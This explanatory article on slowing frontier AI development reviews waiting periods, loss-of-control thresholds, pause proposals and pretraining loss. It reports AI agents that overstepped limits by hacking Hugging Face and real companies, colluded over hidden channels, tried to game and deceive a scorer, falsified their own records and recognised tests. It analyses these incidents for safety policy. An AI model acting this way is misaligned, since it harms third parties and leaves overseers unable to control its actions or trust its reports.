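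Research would continue during the waiting period, because the company could keep using its previous model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI would improve. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain.

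An example shows why the delay is so short. Suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2.4 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of ordinary research instead of 144. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the difference in ten days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, catching up after the same wait would take 48 days. The rule therefore has little effect on gradual acceleration and a larger effect on sudden jumps, which give people the least time to react.

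Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction. In the growth model's accelerating case, doublings come closer and closer together, and a fixed wait would stop a company from immediately using each new model to develop the next. It would also give staff some time to test the model before it changed anything. Fourteen days is very short for that, since OpenAI needed almost four weeks to decide that Astra was safe enough to release. The rule would also need a clear test of when a model is "significantly" more capable. Otherwise, a company that improved its models a little every week might never have to wait.

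## AI that acts against its developers' intentions

Developers need time to test a new model partly because it may not do what they intend. Loss of control can happen without a human attacker who intends harm, so a threshold for it has to cover both how well a model can act on its own and how strongly it tends to act against its developers' intentions.

An example with invented numbers shows how ability and tendency combine. A company gives its agents a million tasks a year. In one task in 10,000, an agent oversteps its limits in a way that could do serious harm, and 1% of these attempts succeed before anyone stops them, so the company can expect one serious incident a year. If a more capable model has the same tendency but succeeds 20% of the time, the company can expect 20. To get back to one, it would have to reduce the tendency to one task in 200,000 or improve its safeguards until only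 1% of attempts succeed.

### What the frameworks contain

Companies have mostly tried to define this danger through particular abilities. Autonomous replication means a model can copy itself and keep running without its developer's help. Instrumental reasoning means working out what, such as more access or less supervision, would help the model reach its own goals. Companies usually include resistance to shutdown in a broader definition.

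| Company | What a model must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) | Survive and copy itself | Triggered stronger safeguards automatically until October 2024 |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources to keep running, and commit crimes that add up to severe harm | Research subject |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Be able and inclined to undermine its safeguards, or to behave differently in safety tests than in real use | Research subjects |
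| Google DeepMind (September 2025), level 1 | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it would seriously undermine human control | Exploratory |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025), level 2 | Do the same even while someone monitors its outputs, including its written reasoning | Exploratory |

Only OpenAI's second entry refers to what a model is inclined to do. Google DeepMind's definitions in effect depend only on what a model could do if it had the worst inclinations. This is cautious, and abilities are easier to test than inclinations. But as models improve, more of them will cross such a threshold, including models that never misbehave.

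In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic now relies on three claims: its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment. The risk could stay low even if one of these claims were wrong. However, the report lists weaknesses that could affect several of them at once, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

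For a long time, few cases fit these definitions. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a 2025 AISI report found no evidence that models had tried without prompting to copy themselves or underperform on tests. The most serious incidents of 2026 began with the more ordinary behavior of cheating on a test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, and was told that any other method would fail. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off the cyber safeguards it applies to public models.

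Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw, according to METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

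About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had found the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive or tamper with the scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

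They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have cheated successfully on the first day.

The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

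About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with passwords and similar credentials. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. They then gained full control of a cluster of research computers on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says that its customers' data was unaffected. Its security staff noticed the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion, and linked it to that intrusion the next day. One OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know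 how significant that behavior was.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some training and locked away the research model's weights. It now monitors the written reasoning of every model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above whenever the model uses tools in training or testing. It is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

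### Which threshold did the agents cross?

The incident fits the idea of instrumental reasoning much better than it fits the definitions of autonomous replication. As the instrumental convergence thesis would predict, some agents whose final goal was only to pass a test stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group later. OpenAI's account does not describe any agent copying itself or resisting shutdown.

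The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and the alterations were all small and obvious experiments. They were aimed at the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims but less so about oversight, because a record falsified for a scorer can also mislead an investigator.

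The inquiry had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they studied and could remove confidential details from their report. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed any. They also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for a loss-of-control threshold.

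### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

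All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its surroundings were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository; 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Dismissed strong evidence |
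| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Checked, wrongly concluded that it was in a copy of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this case in depth |

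At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that view and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuit of the task.

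The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and changed what it could see. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the preceding work, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

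Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with other agents, hid what they had done or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. Each was trying to finish its assigned task.

AISI had a similar incident in the same month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most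 prominent case.

### Two readings of the same events

Amodei agrees that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but argues that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could have caused a catastrophe. In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This worry was one of two reasons for Amodei's plan to slow development, which the next section covers.

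Others see mainly an engineering problem. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar calls the attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that long-established security practice still determines the outcome.

If the problem is mainly one of engineering, incidents should become rare once companies isolate and monitor their tests properly, and better models shouldn't make the incidents much worse. If Amodei is right, models will keep overstepping in situations that nobody prepared for, and the damage will grow with their abilities, because models that are better at hacking will find flaws that the people who built the controls didn't know about.

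The engineering explanation fits Anthropic's incidents best. The company believes none of them would have happened if the tests had been disconnected from the internet as intended.

OpenAI's incident fits it less well. OpenAI had tested its isolation beforehand, and the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI was not monitoring the reasoning of the models in this test, although it already did so for many of its other models. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions.

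A hundredfold reduction is large, but it may not be enough when a company runs huge numbers of agents. If 1,000 of 20,000 agents would otherwise have attacked something (invented figures), ten still would. One agent set up the message board that 1,200 agents came to use.

In AISI's incident, the models had no barrier to break because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. Better controls would have protected the software project, but they would not have changed Mythos 5's disposition to attack it. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Ordinary controls are therefore practical, at least for tests, but they are harder to apply to an agent that a customer has given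 access to email, money and the internet.

Verma (2026) objects in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies have moved quickly to lock down their systems while their ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind. Anthropic's results give this some support. Its new system for blocking dangerous actions in real time reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents, but one set of monitors that reviews records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

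The engineering reading explains much of how the agents reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. The same pattern has appeared elsewhere. METR has documented dozens of lesser incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In an earlier AISI test that a mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

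A year without incidents wouldn't show which reading is right, since either better isolation or better-behaved models could produce it. Keeping the controls the same and changing only the model would be more informative.

### Testing a model that suspects a test

When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. A later test used a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that a model isn't supposed to leave. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

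This looks like a large drop in the tendency to overstep while abilities were rising, but the models may have detected that they were being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose that testers run 1,000 scenarios, the model mentions suspecting a test in all but 40 of them, and it never misbehaves. If suspicion does not affect its behaviour, the testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If suspicion does affect its behaviour, only those 40 scenarios are informative about real use, and the upper limit rises to about 7%. Even those 40 may not be reliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

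A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better to look safe, which hides a danger, or behave worse because it thinks its victims are simulated, which exaggerates one. Testers can't simply dismiss the second kind of result, because Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated while attacking real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

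Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation. When it added more exercises in good conduct to reinforcement learning, models became less prone to biased reasoning on a test kept out of their training. But in the simulated version of the incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to predict what they would do on the real internet.

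The size of the effect depends partly on how researchers measure suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), gives a figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The figure comes from Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity and counts only cases in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice. In the post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

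How much of the improvement is real depends on whether Mythos 5.2 suspects a test 43% or 96% of the time. A rough calculation can be made by assuming that it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and otherwise oversteps as often as Mythos 5, in 39% of scenarios. If it suspected a test 43% of the time, it would overstep in 22% of scenarios, far more than the 3.1% observed, so most of the improvement would have to be real. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, it would overstep in only 1.6%, and suspicion alone could explain the whole improvement. Neither figure for suspicion comes from the sandbox test, so the calculation can't establish how much of the improvement is real.

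Some real improvement still seems likely. Mythos 5 often behaved badly while claiming to be in a simulation, so suspicion alone doesn't reliably produce good behaviour. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox, even though Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped its choices less often than Mythos 5.2's.

The incidents led Anthropic to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. It kept that rating for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the rating, but says that Anthropic's judgements in marginal cases still come down to "vibes".

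## Proposals to stop or slow at a set point

Some people think developers who can't tell a safe model from one that has merely recognised a test should stop making more capable models until they can. The first such proposal to get wide attention was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The institute published it in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety rules. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs didn't pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

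No leading lab paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Musk launched a rival company, xAI, within months. By December, Google had announced Gemini Ultra, which used more than twice the training compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4.

Altman had a point about the detail. The letter didn't define "powerful", and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size secret. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, perhaps a sixth of GPT-4's total, yet V3 outscored the original GPT-4 on standard tests. A limit set at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed V3 if it was based on compute, but forbidden it if it was based on ability.

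### Where later proposals draw the line

Scientists and campaigners have since proposed other limits. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, Bengio among them, agreed on a list of red lines at a meeting in Beijing. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines as world leaders gathered at the United Nations. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty. The table compares these with the 2023 letter and Amodei's 2026 plan.

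| Proposal | What developers must not do | When they may | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | Train systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | After at least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs don't act |
| Beijing red lines (2024) | Build AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, gain undue power, greatly help people to make weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks alone, or mislead its makers about any of these | No general exception | National governments, starting with a register of large models |
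| Global Call (2025) | Cross lines that governments should agree on by the end of 2026 | For governments to decide | Governments |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Develop superintelligence | When there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Not stated |
| MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | Train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 on further training of an existing one | No fixed date | Member states, led by the US and China, which would track AI chips |
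| Amodei (2026) | Increase capabilities faster than safeguards can keep up | When the company has had time to make the model safe and outside evaluators confirm it | Companies first, then governments |

A ban on superintelligence would allow almost all present uses of AI, which may be why people with so little else in common signed the same statement. But it has the same weakness as Good's threshold, because nobody could be sure that a training run would produce a superintelligence until it had done so.

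Red lines for AI follow an older tradition of arms treaties. Jackson and colleagues explain that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines prohibit some risks outright as intolerable instead of managing them. The Beijing list forbids abilities as well as harmful acts, but an ability can be harder for inspectors to recognise than a landmine because it may appear only under the right test. Read literally, the list's line on cyberattacks probably rules out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells with safeguards. Anyone who wants governments to adopt such a line now has to explain whether companies must withdraw models that have already crossed it.

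The Global Call left governments to choose the red lines, so its main demand was the deadline, which is less than a month away. The most concrete step Amodei mentions for cooperation between the US and China is a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

MIRI's proposed treaty caps training at 10^24 operations, deliberately well below the danger level. The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model used 38 times the cap in 2024. Countries would also have to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group small enough to escape monitoring couldn't exceed the cap quickly.

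Better training methods would weaken this cap, as they would any compute threshold, so the treaty also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. This restriction is the hardest part to enforce, because a few people with a good idea are much harder to find than a data center. It would also ban a lot of harmless work, and governments would agree to it only if they believed the danger was extreme.

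### Amodei's case for slowing down

In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic meant a joint suspension by leading labs in several countries, with effective verification, and both the US and China would have to take part. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the statement was a genuine call to slow down and thought Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed.

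By September, Amodei had changed his mind and wanted an actual slowdown, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face and the growing role of AI in AI research.

Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents, and had little ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn from how they go wrong. Amodei thinks a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk, even if it gave researchers only an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

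This is a good argument about alignment research, but it leaves out the time that governments need. The EU couldn't fine a developer under its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. A six-month pause in 2023 would have given lawmakers more time to prepare, even if it had taught researchers little about misalignment.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

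- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

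None of these steps specifies a number. Companies would continue to train models, but would take "adequate time" to make each one safe. A company in a hurry and a cautious evaluator could disagree about how long that is, and in September nobody had the power to decide. In November, Amodei outlined a US law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as the waiting period described earlier. The proposal to limit pretraining loss, covered in the next section, is an attempt to supply the missing number.

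### The delay to Anthropic's next model

Anthropic had already paused some training once, becoming the second leading lab to pause, after OpenAI. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the company said the pause lasted several weeks and followed the incidents it reported in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that staff moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs.

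The delay announced in November was different because no incident prompted it. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had, and postponed pretraining from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if necessary.

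Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so serious that somebody would probably expose it. The evaluators inside Anthropic could judge this better by comparing the company's chip use before and during the delay.

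### Why Amodei rejects a full stop

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", for three reasons. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. People would lose great benefits, including cures for most major diseases, which Amodei thinks could come within five to ten years. Amodei also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

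The belief that safe AI is possible matters most, because if nobody can control a very powerful AI, neither the hope of cures nor the fear of China is a good reason to build one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models but doesn't think this shows that care will be enough for much more capable ones.

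### Driving in fog

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing to 50 km/h, and the second, with its 14-day waiting period, to about 85. He argues that a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop the car.

Uncertainty about the danger has lessened somewhat since 2023, because researchers can now study models that misbehave. But they could keep studying those models after a stop, so this progress is a reason to spend time on research, not to train more capable models. The better reply to Häggström is that if Anthropic stops alone, its competitors may reach a dangerous level of capability first and cause a disaster for everyone.

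RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrates this with rough numbers. If things would go well about 80% of the time with Anthropic in the lead, but only 60% of the time with anyone else, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

The result changes if stopping alone might persuade others to stop, and if Anthropic might lose the race even if it continues. Suppose a general halt would give a 95% chance of a good outcome (an invented figure). If Anthropic were certain to win by continuing, stopping alone would be better only if it had at least a 57% chance of causing a general halt. If Anthropic had only a 50% chance of winning, continuing would give a 70% chance of a good outcome, and stopping alone would be better if it had a 29% chance of causing a general halt. The case for continuing therefore requires Anthropic to be much safer than its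 rivals and likely to beat them.

Häggström and others who want companies to stop even if others don't reject this kind of bargaining. Supporters call the policy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Häggström lists Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, among those who have defended it against the writer Scott Alexander.

Amodei argues that a leading company such as Anthropic can push its competitors towards safer practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits, but concedes that its lead also speeds up AI development across the industry. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate.

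### Who should set the pace?

David Karpf objects to companies setting the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he assumes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Anthropic was winning the race, that its proposals all benefited Anthropic, and that Amodei's worries had not delayed the company's plans to sell shares to the public. The sale went ahead in November.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks, but they are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that authority to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. Karpf also expects evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff, doing similar work for a fifth of the pay, to eventually apply for jobs there.

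Amodei's second essay answers part of this by proposing a law that would require evaluators at every frontier company, mostly leave states free to adopt stricter rules, and not weaken companies' liability for harm. METR's assessment of Anthropic also shows that an outsider can publish an unwelcome finding, though Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. Karpf's objection stands until such a law passes, because a company can withdraw access that it gave voluntarily.

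### Rivals, patients and antitrust law

The usual objection to any slowdown is that China won't join it. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up all of it. He proposes to keep restricting chip exports while seeking an agreement, and Mowshowitz agrees that the US can still take reasonable precautions. Chinese progress may also depend partly on American progress, since developers can train models on the outputs of better ones. If so, slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. These replies work for a delay of months, but a delay of years probably needs China's consent, which is why MIRI and Anthropic's June proposal both made Chinese participation essential.

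If AI would save lives, delaying it also means more people die. Amodei, who survived an early cancer and whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, feels the urgency of medical progress personally. Supporters of a pause can reply that a delay only postpones these benefits while a catastrophe would destroy them, and that medical researchers could keep using existing models under a limit on new training. Neither point helps a patient who dies during the delay, so whether a delay is justified depends on how much danger it removes. The section on how experts weigh the dangers against the benefits covers attempts to calculate this.

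Competition law may stop companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they all want to. Rivals that jointly hold back their products can harm customers, whatever their motives. A lawsuit filed in September alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division made an illegal agreement of this kind. The best solution is for governments to set the limit, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors. A company can also delay its own model without consulting anyone, as Anthropic did.

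### A lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to order Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The labs had declined to do this in 2023. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

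The claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing superintelligence or AI as capable as people, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue the companies are creating a public nuisance. They say they have suffered harm themselves because they had to divert resources from other work.

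Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. It also quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

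These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they don't establish that building a new model is unlawful. The five practices also vary in how easily a judge could define them. A court can determine as a matter of fact whether an agent broke into somebody's computer, but a judge who banned the development of superintelligence would have to decide which training runs count. The nonprofits may therefore have a better chance of winning an order against particular conduct than of winning a general freeze.

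By 13 November, no company had filed a response and no court had ruled. On 18 November, Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reported no further step.

Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and its motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They seek penalties over harm to ChatGPT users and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values, which, as earlier sections showed, no test can yet establish.

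## Pretraining loss as a shared limit

To limit how capable AI becomes, a judge or regulator would need something to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss. Unlike most earlier proposals, his included data from inside a leading company.

### What the loss measures

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how testers score these predictions. They show the model the first three words and check what probability it gave to "chocolate" as the fourth. They do this for every token in a text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

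*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n*

This is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. If a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 20% and 80%, the three terms would be 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and the loss would be their average, 0.84. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 2.3, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

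OpenAI measures loss on part of its own codebase. Outsiders have never seen the code, so models are unlikely to have memorised it from the internet. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the people who built that model, quotes one of them calling the codebase the best such test they had.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main losses that Pachocki gave. The conversions in the table assume natural logarithms. The last column is one divided by the perplexity.

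| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

The differences look small because they are averages per token, but they add up over a longer text. On a typical 100-token stretch of the test code, the model with a loss of 0.76 assigns the correct sequence a probability about three million times as high as GPT-4 does.

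### Why prediction might reflect general ability

Pachocki's argument starts from data compression. A token takes fewer bits to store when a model assigns it a higher probability, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token, and 0.76 to about 1.10. Pachocki thinks that training a compressor on a huge amount of data produces a model's intelligence, and that most other techniques only harness it.

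Models learn spelling and grammar easily, and after that they have to improve their predictions in other ways. Working out what an unfamiliar program is for helps a model predict the next line, and being able to do the mathematics helps it predict the end of a proof.

Tokens like these may be rare, which makes the average loss hard to interpret. Suppose 1% of tokens require real understanding, and a new model raises the probability it gives them from 10% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the loss falls by 0.01 × ln 9, or 0.022. Slightly better guesses about how OpenAI's programmers name their variables could produce the same drop, so a drop in loss doesn't show which ability has improved. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

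An important advantage of loss over training compute is that it reflects better training methods as well as more chips. Developers can also forecast loss before a training run and check it during the run, long before a finished model is ready for capability evaluations.

### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 will be, and warns that companies may not be testing for them. Capability thresholds require somebody to name a danger beforehand. The best reason to consider a limit on loss is that it could also cover dangers nobody has thought of.

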